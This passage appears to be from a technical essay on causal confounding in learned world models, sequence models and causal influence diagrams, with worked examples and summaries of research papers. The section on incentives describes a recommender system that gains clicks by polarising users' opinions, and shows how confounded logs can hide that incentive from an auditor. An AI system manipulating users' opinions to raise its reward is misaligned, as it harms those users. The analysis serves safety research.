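A latent model can do the same without generating an image, but feeding back a predicted state is not enough. If the model is deterministic, its predicted state depends only on the starting state and the actions. Suppose it encodes a teddy as 1 and a grizzly as −1, and learns to predict one step at a time with a squared-error loss. After "visit" it will predict 0, the average of the two. If the reward prediction is linear, the predicted reward for hugging at 0 is 0.25. That is correct for a fixed action, but no rule can use the predicted state to choose different actions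 for teddies and grizzlies, because that state is always 0. If engineers instead train the model on sequences of recorded actions and fit only the reward at the end, it will learn 0.85, as MuZero's model would.

MAC predicts the state ten steps ahead from the current state and ten actions, then starts the next chunk from its own prediction. It can simulate 100 steps with ten predictions, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate. In a test on a button puzzle, a one-step model's errors grew without limit, while longer chunks reduced them substantially. However, MAC does not predict the nine intermediate states in each chunk.

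This seems to have done little harm in the simulated manipulation tasks that Park and colleagues studied. MAC succeeded in 99% of episodes on a 20-button puzzle and 30% on a task with eight cubes, where none of the other model-based methods exceeded 1%. A deterministic network was enough in these benchmarks, which suggests that chance had little influence on the intermediate states. MAC and the other model-based methods never succeeded in the largest maze for a simulated humanoid. Park and colleagues attribute that failure to the difficulty of predicting contact with the ground.

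For random or partly observed environments, they suggest replacing the deterministic network with a flow model, which can represent a distribution of outcomes. This would not help in FuzzyBear, because the flow model would learn that 90% of the bears in "visit, hug" sequences were teddies and would still predict an average reward of 0.85. MAC also considers only chunks that the behaviour policy is likely to produce, which protects it from unfamiliar actions. But this restriction would not exclude "visit, hug", which accounts for half of the recorded visits.

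### The same bias without a transition model

Some reinforcement learning methods skip the transition model and directly learn a critic, a function that estimates the value of an action or a chunk of actions. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) shows that a critic for chunks has the same bias if the recorded actions depended on the intermediate states. The paper measures the problem by comparing the states in the log with the states that would result from replaying the same actions regardless of the intermediate states. In FuzzyBear, hugs in the log follow a meeting with a teddy 90% of the time, while replayed hugs would do so 50% of the time. The total variation distance between these two distributions is 0.4.

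It matters whether this distance is small on average or for every sequence. Suppose that an agent hugs 2% of teddies, never hugs grizzlies and otherwise runs. Hugs are so rare that the average distance over states and actions is only 0.01. But every recorded hug was of a teddy, so the critic assigns "visit, hug" a value of 1, when its true value is 0.25. Li and colleagues prove that a small average distance is therefore not enough to guarantee a good policy. If the distance is at most ε for every recorded sequence, and the same holds for data from an optimal policy whose chunks the log also covers, the loss is at most

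3ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^h)),

where γ is the discount factor, h is the chunk length and each reward lies between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.4, this limit exceeds the highest total reward any policy could earn, so it guarantees nothing.

Li and colleagues propose a policy that carries out only the first part of a chunk before it observes the environment and chooses again. In a task with three cubes, a policy that committed to 25 actions at a time succeeded in 21% of episodes. Their method succeeded in 98%, using the same chunk length for the critic but only five actions at a time for the policy. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the bias, because a policy with shorter outputs is also easier to learn.

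Choosing again after each action would not be enough in AvoidFuzzyBear, because the first action of the preferred chunk already takes the agent to the forest. One of the guarantees for this approach requires that the outcome vary little among cases with the same starting state and chunk, but after "visit, hug" the outcome is either 1 or −0.5.

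## Sequence models that predict both actions and observations

A transition model takes actions as inputs and predicts only what follows them. Other systems use a single network trained to predict the next item in whole records of interaction, in which actions alternate with observations (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …). The network can then choose an action by sampling from its own prediction and go on to predict the result, much as a language model samples a word and then predicts the next.

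Each action the network samples is added to its input, where it looks just like a demonstrator's action in the training data. If the demonstrators knew something that the records omit, their actions were evidence about it, and the network has learned to use that evidence. The network's own actions carry no such evidence, but it treats them as if they did. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). Unlike a partial model, the network can make this error even when it receives every recorded observation.

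### The prize-or-frog problem

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is in box θ, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability. An expert who knows θ always opens the box with the prize. The records contain the box he opened, a, and its contents, o, but not θ.

A network trained on these records learns that p(a) = 1/2 for each box and that the prize always follows. Both predictions are correct for the expert. Now suppose the network samples box 1 as its own choice and predicts what is inside. By Bayes' rule,

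p(θ=1|a=1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

p(prize|a=1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

If it had sampled box 2, it would have predicted a prize there with the same certainty. Under an intervention, θ keeps its original probabilities:

p(prize|do(a=1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

This happens even when the expert is imperfect. If he opened the right box 80% of the time, the network would predict a prize with probability 0.8, but the correct probability would still be 0.5.

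The correction requires knowing the causal order, which the records do not show. If a stagehand slipped the prize into whichever box someone picked, the records would look the same. But the choice would then determine θ, and Ortega and colleagues show that p(prize|do(a)) would be 1.

### The factor that an intervention drops

Once the box is open, its contents are also evidence about θ. Treating the action as an observation or as an intervention gives two different posteriors:

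- conditioning: p(θ|a,o) ∝ p(θ) × p(a|θ) × p(o|θ,a)
- intervening: p(θ|do(a),o) ∝ p(θ) × p(o|θ,a)

The intervention drops only p(a|θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would take action a. That factor belongs in the formula when an expert acted, but when the network acted, the formula needs the probability that the network would choose a if the truth were θ. The network chose without access to θ, so this probability is the same for both boxes and cancels. The factor for the result, p(o|θ,a), stays in both formulas, so an agent can still learn from the effects of its actions.

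If the network opens box 1 and finds a frog, the intervening formula correctly gives box 2 as the prize's location. The conditioning formula gives zero for both boxes, because a perfect expert never finds a frog.

An agent's own action is sometimes real evidence about something it does not cause. Suppose two copies of the same model answer the same question separately. Both answers depend on the shared weights, so each copy's answer is evidence about the other's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with their observations and deliberately use this kind of evidence. Such evidence would not help with the boxes, because nothing links the network's choice to the location of the prize.

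### Several steps

Over several steps, the conditioning formula includes a factor for every past action:

p(θ|a₁…a_t, o₁…o_t) ∝ p(θ) × Π_i p(a_i|θ, history) × p(o_i|θ, history, a_i).

The interventional version omits all the action factors and keeps the rest. In the conditioning version, false evidence from the actions accumulates alongside real evidence from the observations and can outweigh it.

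Ortega and colleagues show this with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A noisy expert who knows which arm is best plays it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the network plays arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, by 3 (0.75/0.25). But conditioning on the action also multiplies these odds by 6 (0.6/0.1), so they double. The two methods then predict the following chances of a payout.

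| Play | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| First play of arm 3 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Second play of arm 3, after winning nothing on the first | 0.625 | 0.288 |

With conditioning, the network assigns a higher probability to an arm being the best after losing on it. Repeatedly playing an arm that is not the best multiplies the odds in favour of that arm by about 3.5 per play (the geometric mean) with conditioning, but by about 0.58 with interventions.

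Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times, for 20 plays each time, sampling the actions from the model. Two of the three runs with conditioning settled on a wrong arm, while all three with interventions found the best arm and played it in 14 of their last 15 plays combined. Three runs are too few to estimate how often each method fails, but the pattern is the one expected from the odds.

Unlimited computing power would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study an idealised predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis about the joint sequence of actions and observations. Its own actions change these weights. They prove that, for some sequences of actions, the predictor never settles on the right predictions, even in an environment where each observation repeats the last action.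 These sequences are not computable, however, and a real agent might never produce one. If the predictor's probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, it eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions.

### Training on the model's own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy in which the network acts during training. It learns from two kinds of target:

- For observations, the network predicts what will happen next, and the loss is −log of the probability it gave to what actually happened. They call this factual teaching.
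- For actions, the network predicts what the expert would do and then samples its own action. The expert, who knows θ, reveals what he would have done, and the loss is −log of the probability the network gave to that. They call this counterfactual teaching. Only the network's own action enters the history.

They prove that a sufficiently flexible network trained this way learns p(o_t | do(a₁…a_t), o₁…o_{t−1}), the correct prediction of each outcome. The network chooses every action in its history without access to θ, so the actions in this training data are uninformative about θ and there is no false association to learn.

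Counterfactual teaching requires an expert who knows the hidden variable θ and can respond to any history the network produces, including histories full of mistakes. Recorded demonstrations cannot replace this expert. If the expert opened box 1 in a recording but the network samples box 2, the recording does not show what was in box 2. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 2 would change θ halfway through the sequence, because the expert opened that box knowing the prize was there. This problem would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence. Ortega and colleagues leave open the problem of learning only from demonstrations, and argue that solving it requires assumptions about the hidden variable.

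However, the expert is needed only for the action targets. The observation loss does not involve the expert's choices, so a network that only has to predict outcomes can learn them by acting and recording the results. Online data pass Schulte and Poupart's test for the same reason.

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used a simulated padlock with 15 switches to test training without an expert. The correct settings for ten switches were the same in every game, but those for the other five changed. The experts in the training games knew the whole code, so they never needed to try a switch twice. A small transformer trained on these games therefore learned to predict that the lock would open after it had set the last five switches, even though it could only guess their correct settings.

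Douglas and colleagues measured the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and true probabilities that the lock would open. After training on the experts' games, the model had a divergence of 1.386. They then trained it further on games it had played itself, with unsuccessful games labelled as failures, and the divergence fell to 0.177. Giving a probability of 1/4 to an event that is certain to happen produces a divergence of 1.386, and giving it 0.84 produces about 0.177. The model opened the lock only slightly more often, 17.1% of the time compared with 16.3% before, so the improvement was in its predictions. The experts' games were still useful, because a model trained only on random play opened the lock 0.05% of the time.

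This result depended on the real outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that training a language model on its own text will only confirm its delusions. Such text contains the model's guesses, but often nothing that shows whether they were right.

Conversations add a further difficulty, because either party may have written any given word and the correct prediction depends on which one did. Ortega and colleagues therefore recommend using different symbols for a word the network generates and the same word from the other party. For three words with two possible values each, this increases the number of possible histories from 8 to 64, and the network needs suitable training for all of them.

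### When the error disappears

As with a transition model, the error disappears if no hidden variable influenced the demonstrator's actions, or if the observations before each action reveal that variable. If the observations showed which box held the prize, the network's own choice would provide no further evidence about the prize's location. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible in many domains because the observations are informative enough.

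Informative observations make the error rarer, but it can still be large for particular actions. Suppose the network receives a label that names the right box 95% of the time. The expert ignores the label because he knows where the prize is. If the network samples its actions from its predictions of what the expert would do, it opens the labelled box 95% of the time. It then predicts a prize with certainty when the true probability is 0.95, which is a small error. In the other 5% of cases, it opens the unlabelled box and predicts a prize with the same certainty, when the true probability is 0.05.

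On average, the network overestimates its chance of success by only 0.095, compared with 0.5 without the label. But a planner has to compare both boxes, and it would have no reason to follow the label because it would get a prediction of 1 for each.

### Conditioning on a desired result

Some sequence models receive a goal as input. The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, receives the total reward it should achieve and generates actions that went with that reward in the data. Ortega and colleagues point out that giving a model a goal as input can cause the same error. The model processes the goal like a result that somebody achieved, although a goal that an agent sets for itself is not evidence about the world.

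Suppose a mountain pass is open half the time. Compared with the main road, it is 10 minutes faster when open and 20 minutes slower when closed. The drivers in the log did not know whether it was open and tossed a coin to choose their route. Everyone who saved 10 minutes took the pass on a day when it was open, so a model conditioned on saving 10 minutes will always choose the pass and predict success, although the pass is 5 minutes slower on average. The error comes from conditioning on the result. The log is unconfounded, so a model conditioned only on the route would have predicted the correct average.

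Douglas and colleagues describe a related error in which the hidden variable is the agent's future behaviour. In their game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player does next, and every other sequence loses. If the training data come from random players, 1/8 of all games are wins with three diamonds and 1/4 are wins that start with a heart. A model conditioned on winning will therefore start with a heart two-thirds of the time.

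In the data, starting with a diamond leads to a win only a quarter of the time, because random players rarely choose two more diamonds. But the conditioned model would always choose two more, so it would always win from there. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence. Repeatedly retraining the model on the games it wins shrinks the mismatch, and the probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1. They prove that this procedure converges to an optimal policy in any finite, fully observed problem where each attempt either succeeds or fails, provided the original policy sometimes takes each action.

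They also tried two rounds of retraining on tic-tac-toe against a random opponent. With a win counting 1 and a draw 0.5, the model's average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.83. Its measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The theorem guarantees a decline only in the limit, so this does not contradict it, but the experiment gives no direct evidence that reduced incoherence caused the improvement.

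### World-action models

A world-action model predicts a future first, such as the next second of video, and then infers an action that goes with it. Yu compares such models with behaviour cloning, which predicts the demonstrator's action directly, and with planners that use a world model to compare actions. The comparison between the world-action model and behaviour cloning assumes that both receive the same inputs and the same demonstrations, that both can represent the true distributions and fit them perfectly, and that the world-action model samples futures in proportion to their learned probabilities. Under these assumptions the two choose actions identically, because

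Σ_y p(y|h) × p(a|h,y) = p(a|h),

where h is the history and y the future.

A world-action model trained on the earlier driving log, without the tail lights, would predict near-collisions in 9.2% of its futures. It would infer braking from 60.2% of those futures and from 31.3% of the safe ones, so it would brake 34% of the time, as the drivers did. But its braking would not depend on the lead car, so the actual near-collision rate would be 19.3%, as calculated in the first section.

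If the model were restricted to generating safe futures, it would brake 31.3% of the time, and the near-collision rate would rise slightly, to 19.8%. Drivers in the log braked less often in moments that ended safely, because fewer of those moments were dangerous to begin with.

Yu also shows how to turn a world-action model into a transition model with Bayes' rule. For braking in the driving example, this gives 0.092 × 0.602 / 0.34 = 0.163, the same confounded estimate as before. The conversion recovers p(y|h,a), which equals the effect of the action only if consistency and positivity hold and there is no hidden common cause.

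Yu's separation result uses two environments and two actions. The demonstrator always takes the first action, which yields 1/2 in both environments. The second action yields 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The demonstrations are the same in both environments, so any method that learns only from them must choose the second action with the same probability p in both. Compared with the best action, it loses (1 − p)/2 where the second action yields 1 and p/2 where it yields 0, so its worst-case loss is at least 1/4. Behaviour cloning and the world-action model never try the second action, and their worst-case loss is 1/2. A learner that tries it once identifies the environment and has no loss afterwards.

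The advantage here comes from the experiment, because a world model fitted to the same demonstrations would also have a worst-case loss of at least 1/4. The paper is entirely theoretical, so it does not show how large the difference would be for trained networks. Yu also accepts that predicting the future first may have practical benefits, such as making it easier to learn from video.

### Measurements in language models

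Douglas and colleagues suggest that self-delusion could explain why language models elaborate on their own false claims. Suppose a model lacks the information to identify a paper's author and outputs "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so a model trained on their writing will treat the name as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and continue accordingly.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated self-delusion in language-model agents, though several have measured related behaviour. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities and then gave it a chance to change its answer, sometimes with advice. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when it could not see its first answer and in 13.1% when it could. Self-delusion would produce this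 difference, but so would a general tendency to stay consistent.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) had models keep a running total of numbers from a list and inserted errors into their earlier answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at later steps. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. The prompt contained everything needed for the task, so the errors could not have been evidence about a hidden fact that affected the right answer. They might have been evidence about how careful the writer was, which would make the drop in accuracy closer to predictor-policy incoherence.

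Two studies used slot-machine problems like the one above. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the small model Gemma2 2B increasingly favoured whichever action appeared most often in its context, even if that action paid poorly. A 27-billion-parameter version largely avoided this. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek on two equally good arms. The models almost always started with the arm labelled X, and early wins made them more likely to stay with it. Copying frequent actions or preferring the first label could explain these results without any inference about which arm is best.

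In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered difficult science questions after seeing a mistake, and more than 75% of their wrong answers repeated it. The mistakes came from users as well as the models' own earlier turns, so the effect is not specific to self-generated text.

Researchers could test for the delusion directly with the prize-or-frog problem. They would show a model the same choice of box twice, presented once as the choice of an expert who knew where the prize was and once as the model's own earlier guess, and ask each time for the probability of a prize. The correct answer is 1 for the expert's choice and 1/2 for the model's guess. Any excess over 1/2 in the second case would measure the delusion.

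## Causal influence diagrams and where the learned model fits in them

Causal influence diagrams are causal graphs of decision problems. AI safety researchers use them to work out which parts of the world an agent would benefit from influencing. An action in a diagram has no probability until someone chooses a policy, whereas a sequence model assigns a probability to every action and can therefore wrongly treat its own action as evidence. If the numbers in a diagram come from a learned transition model, any confounding in the model's training logs carries over to the diagram.

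### The parts of a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define a causal influence diagram as a directed graph without loops that has three types of node:

- Chance nodes stand for facts that the agent does not choose, such as whether the lead car brakes.
- Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices.
- Utility nodes stand for the quantities whose sum the agent tries to maximise.

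An arrow into a chance or utility node represents a causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent knows the value of the variable the arrow starts from when it decides. In the driving example, an information link runs from the camera's view of the road to the planner's decision, but none runs from the lead car's braking to that decision.

The structural version of a causal influence diagram gives each chance and utility node a function of its parents and independent noise, as in the structural causal models that hindsight queries require. The decision node has no function until a policy supplies one, which computes the decision from the variables with information links into the node and, if the policy is random, from its own noise. Adding a policy turns the diagram into an ordinary structural causal model, in which every variable has a distribution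 and the do-operator works as usual.

### A decision without a distribution

Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, explains the special status of decisions with the example of a person who has a headache and may take aspirin. The person needs two probability distributions for how long the headache will last, one if they take the aspirin and one if they don't, and they choose the option whose distribution they prefer. They don't need a probability that they will take the aspirin.

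Control theory treats actions the same way. As Ortega and colleagues point out, the controller is outside the probability model, and an action is an index that picks one distribution from a family. An index is not evidence about anything, so engineers get the interventional answer even if they call this "conditioning on the action". Using Bayes' rule to infer the lead car's behaviour from the planner's braking would require a probability of braking, which the diagram does not contain.

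The notation p(s'|s,a) has two meanings. Control textbooks treat a as an index that selects a distribution over s', whereas in logged data a is a random variable with its own causes. A trained network that takes an action as input looks like a family of distributions indexed by a, but it was trained to fit a conditional probability.

Once the planner has a policy, its actions have a distribution. But the policy's only inputs are the variables with information links to the action and the policy's own noise. So by Schulte and Poupart's lemma, conditioning on the action gives the same result as intervening on it, given the linked variables.

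### Decision processes as diagrams

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw three versions of a Markov decision process.

In the diagram of a known process, each state and each action has an arrow to the next state, and each state has an arrow to its reward. The only information link into an action comes from the current state. The agent already knows the transition and reward functions, so it would learn nothing more from the past.

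In the diagram of an unknown process, a node Θ_T represents what the agent does not know about the transitions, and has an arrow to every state after the first. A second node, Θ_R, has arrows to the rewards. The agent cannot observe either node, but its experience is evidence about both, so past states, actions and rewards now have information links into each action.

In a partially observed process, each state has an arrow to an observation. The information links come from observations and past rewards, not from the states. Unknown parameters don't need separate nodes, because they can be part of the unobserved state.

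A planner with a fixed transition model plans as if the first diagram applied, with the learned model in place of the true transition function. The third diagram is the one that applies to the driving planner, because the lead car's braking is part of the state but not of the observation.

The second diagram represents learning from the agent's own experience. To represent learning from someone else's log, we would have to add the log as a node with an information link into the agent's actions. The log depends on Θ_T, the demonstrators' policy, and whatever the demonstrators responded to. If we draw only the arrow from Θ_T to the log, we assume that the logged frequencies reflect the environment alone.

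### The training graph and the deployment graph

The driving log came from a different graph from the one the planner acts in. In the training graph, arrows run from the lead car's braking to the driver's action and to near-collisions. In the deployment graph, the planner's decision replaces the driver's action, and the arrow from the lead car's braking to the action is gone.

| Probability | Training graph | Deployment graph | Safe to copy? |
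|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car brakes | 0.3 | 0.3 | yes, unless the lead driver reacts to the planner |
| Car behind brakes | 0.9 if the lead car brakes, 0.1 if not | none until the planner has a policy | no |
| Near-collision, given both cars' actions | 0.2 if both brake, 0.8 if only the lead car does, 0.02 otherwise | the same | yes |
| Near-collision, given only the action of the car behind | 0.163 for braking, 0.055 for keeping speed | 0.074 for braking, 0.254 for keeping speed | no |

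The pooled model learns the last row. The mistake is easy to make because the simplest deployment diagram, with one arrow from the decision to near-collisions, is correct. Everitt and colleagues allow modellers to leave out a variable unless it is needed to account for a non-causal correlation. If the planner can't detect the lead car's braking, then braking affects only near-collisions in the deployment graph, so we can average over it and leave it out. In the training graph, braking has to stay because it is a common cause of the decision and near-collisions.

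Dawid combines the two graphs by adding a regime indicator, F. It has one value for each intervention, here "brake" and "keep speed", and an idle value, ∅, for the regime in which the drivers chose for themselves and produced the log. Like a decision, F has no distribution, and *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) treats it as a parameter. In *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012), the values of F can be whole strategies, so F also covers policy interventions.

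With A for the action and Y for the outcome, the condition for copying a learned probability into the deployment diagram is

Y ⊥ F | A,

which means that once we know the action, it makes no difference to the distribution of the outcome whether someone imposed the action or the driver chose it. On the graph, F has an arrow to A but none to Y. The pooled driving model fails this condition, because the near-collision rate for each action differs between the regimes. The condition holds once we also condition on the lead car's braking, which has the same distribution in every regime. Dawid calls such a variable a sufficient covariate.

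Dawid explains what would justify the condition by separating the action a person was going to take from the action that actually happens. We can do this for the drivers by working out how often each group would have near-collisions under either action.

| What the driver was going to do | Share of moments | Near-collision rate if the car brakes | Near-collision rate if it keeps speed |
|---|---|---|---|
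| brake | 0.34 | 0.163 | 0.639 |
| keep speed | 0.66 | 0.028 | 0.055 |
| either | 1 | 0.074 | 0.254 |

The log contains only cases in which the driver did what he intended, so it supplies 0.163 and 0.055, but planning requires the rates in the bottom row. Copying the logged rates into that row would be safe if the two rates in each column were equal. The log can't be used to test this, because it has no case of a driver who intended to brake but kept his speed. Dawid therefore requires an argument from outside the data for treating the rates as equal, and considers randomisation the most convincing one.

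### Incentives in a diagram with the wrong numbers

Researchers often use these diagrams to analyse incentives without knowing any probabilities. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X by a comparison. Take an optimal policy, and ask what would happen to expected utility if X alone responded as though the agent had made some other decision d. There is an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy π*,

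E_π*[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E_π*[U | observations],

where U is the total utility and X_d is the value X would have under d. They prove that a diagram permits such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

Their example is a system that recommends posts and receives utility for clicks. The posts affect users' opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change opinions. A graph "permits" an incentive if some set of functions on the graph would produce it. Whether a particular system has the incentive, and which action serves it, depends on the numerical values in that system's functions.

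In the driving diagram, a path runs from the decision through near-collisions to utility. Both the correct numbers and the copied ones produce an incentive to control near-collisions, but with the copied numbers the planner acts on that incentive by keeping its speed, which causes more near-collisions.

Confounding can also hide an incentive. Suppose that half of a site's users are prone to polarisation, which the log does not record. Prone users end up polarised with probability 0.9 after a political post and 0.6 after an apolitical one. For the others, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. Human editors who knew their readers used to choose the posts, and they showed political ones to 20% of prone users and 80% of the rest. In their log,

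p(polarised | political) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50

p(polarised | apolitical) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50.

Suppose 65% of users end up polarised if the system shows everyone political posts, compared with 35% if it shows everyone apolitical ones. If polarised users click 50% of the time and others 30%, whatever the post, the true click rates are 43% for political posts and 37% for apolitical ones, so the system benefits from polarising people. An auditor who filled in the diagram from the log would get 40% for both and wrongly conclude that it does not. A system that later learned from its own trials would learn the difference.

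The error can affect the graph as well as the numbers. If the auditor drew arrows only where a trained model's predictions respond to the action, the arrow from posts to opinions would be missing, and the theorem would rule out an incentive that exists. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires known causal relationships, but say that these often follow from the design of the agent and its objective. That is reasonable for an arrow from clicks to reward, which the designers built, but it helps less with an arrow from posts to opinions.

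Their proposed fix for the recommender also depends on training data. They would reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that the system gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. But they note that this model must predict what the user would click without the influence of earlier posts. Clicks in ordinary logs reflect both the original preferences and that influence, so they suggest training the model on posts offered individually.

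### Whether influence diagrams need a causal reading

Decision analysts used influence diagrams for years without giving the arrows a causal meaning. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) notes that an ordinary influence diagram represents conditional independence, but judges it adequate for making decisions under uncertainty. One example is a bet on a fair coin. For any given toss, betting the other way would change whether you win, so by their definition the bet is a cause of winning. But the probability of winning is 1/2 either way, so the diagram needs no arrow from the bet to the win, and leaving it out does not lead to a worse bet.

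This seems right about the arrows, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use a confounded model. Every probability in Heckerman and Shachter's diagrams is conditional on the decisions, and in their framework nothing causes a decision. The probability of winning after betting heads is therefore p(win|do(heads)), and a decision analyst can ask the decision maker for it. A transition model learns its probabilities from a log in which the actions did have causes, so someone still has to show that those probabilities describe the actions' effects.

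Dawid takes a similar view of arrows. In his diagrams, only the independences that involve the regime indicator have causal content, and the direction of an arrow has no further causal meaning. For example, an arrow from an instrument to a treatment can be correct even if the two merely share a cause. He also warns that a graph can fit every independence in the logged data and still be wrong under intervention. To choose well, a planner needs probabilities that stay the same when it starts choosing the actions, whether or not each arrow represents a cause.

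Incentive analysis requires causal arrows, for example to determine whether an agent would benefit from controlling a variable. The one exception is determining whether it would benefit from observing a variable before it decides. Everitt and colleagues show why the arrows are needed with pairs of diagrams that have the same joint distribution under every policy but imply different incentives. All of these diagrams count as causal under an earlier, looser definition by Heckerman and Shachter, which mainly restricts what lies downstream of the decision.

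Suppose that a post completely determines a user's opinion. Knowing the opinion then adds nothing to a prediction of clicks from the post. One diagram has a path from posts to opinions to clicks, and another has separate arrows from posts to opinions and from posts to clicks. Both predict the same click rate for every policy, so either is good enough for choosing posts, but only the first contains an incentive to change opinions. A randomised trial of posts could not distinguish the two diagrams. Distinguishing them would take an experiment that changed opinions in some other way and then measured clicks.

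## Which decision theory a planner using the model follows

An influence diagram leaves the policy open, so a planner also needs a rule for getting from probabilities to a choice. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, compare three such rules. Each chooses the action a that maximises one of the following sums, written here with the observed state s included and with U(s') for the utility of the next state:

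- Savage's rule: Σ_s' P_a(s') × U(s')
- evidential decision theory (EDT): Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) × U(s')
- causal decision theory (CDT): Σ_s' p(s'|s,do(a)) × U(s')

Leonard Savage's rule takes a distribution P_a for each action as given. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) each specify that distribution. EDT chooses the action that would be the best news, and CDT chooses the action with the best expected effect. They differ only in how they weight a hidden fact u. EDT uses p(u|s,a), as a fitted transition model does, while CDT uses p(u|s), which gives the effect of the action.

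A network fitted to logs returns p(s'|s,a), so a planner using it computes the evidential sum, even though the planner's code looks like Savage's rule with the network supplying P_a. Engineers could make it a causal planner without changing the search by swapping in a network that returns p(s'|s,do(a)). In the driving example, the planner would keep speed under the evidential sum and brake under the causal sum.

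When the two distributions are equal, the two sums are equal for any utility function, and the planner makes the choice CDT recommends. The choices can also agree when the distributions differ. For example, the hockey coach overestimated the value of a shot by a factor of two, but both theories would have recommended ordering it.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes EDT as needing only a probability distribution, and CDT as needing causal structure as well. Meulemans and colleagues give this difference as one reason for building their theory on a version of EDT, since current foundation and dynamics models estimate conditional probabilities and "do not easily allow for causal intervention". Their other reason is that EDT lets agents cooperate in ways that CDT rules out. The first reason explains why the evidential sum is easy to compute, but not why anyone should use it to choose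 actions.

### The toxoplasmosis problem

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a parasite that makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill. An older version of the problem uses a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer, which is confusing because smoking does cause cancer in reality. In the parasite version, someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it adds 1 to the agent's utility, and having the parasite subtracts 10. Half of all people are infected. Infected people pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2, so by Bayes' rule 80% of those who pet it are infected, compared with 20% of those who don't.

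| Action | Value under EDT | Value under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Pet the kitten | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 |
| Don't pet it | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5 |

EDT recommends refusing the kitten and CDT recommends petting it. The evidential values are correct averages for the people who do each thing, so a transition model trained on their records would return −7 for petting and −2 for refusing. But refusing does not cure the infection. Half the people would be infected whether everybody refused or everybody petted the kitten, so the average utility would be −5 if they all refused and −4 if they all petted it.

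A weak correlation is enough to produce the conflict. If infected people pet the kitten with probability c and healthy people with probability 1 − c, EDT recommends refusing when c exceeds 0.55. Under CDT, petting is better by 1 for any value of c.

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers get. By that standard, EDT does worse than CDT here. They think CDT does worse in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has filled a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice, so they endorse neither theory.

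### Knowing one's own motives

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that EDT, properly applied, gives the same answer as causal decision theory. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the argument, known as the tickle defence. Eells assumed that a hidden cause influences a rational agent's action by changing the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that already knows its own beliefs and desires then learns nothing more about the hidden cause from its action. The name comes from a simpler case, in which the agent, before choosing, feels a tickle that reveals whether the hidden cause is present.

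Suppose the parasite works by producing a craving for cats, which 90% of infected people and 10% of healthy people have. People with the craving pet the kitten with probability 0.875 and people without it with probability 0.125, whether or not they are infected. Overall, infected people still pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2. But an agent that notices it has the craving is infected with probability 0.9 whether or not it pets the kitten.

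| What the agent notices | EDT's value for petting | EDT's value for not petting |
|---|---|---|
| a craving | 0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × 1 = −8 | 0.9 × (−10) = −9 |
| no craving | 0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × 1 = 0 | 0.1 × (−10) = −1 |

EDT now recommends petting the kitten in both cases, by the same margin of 1 as CDT.

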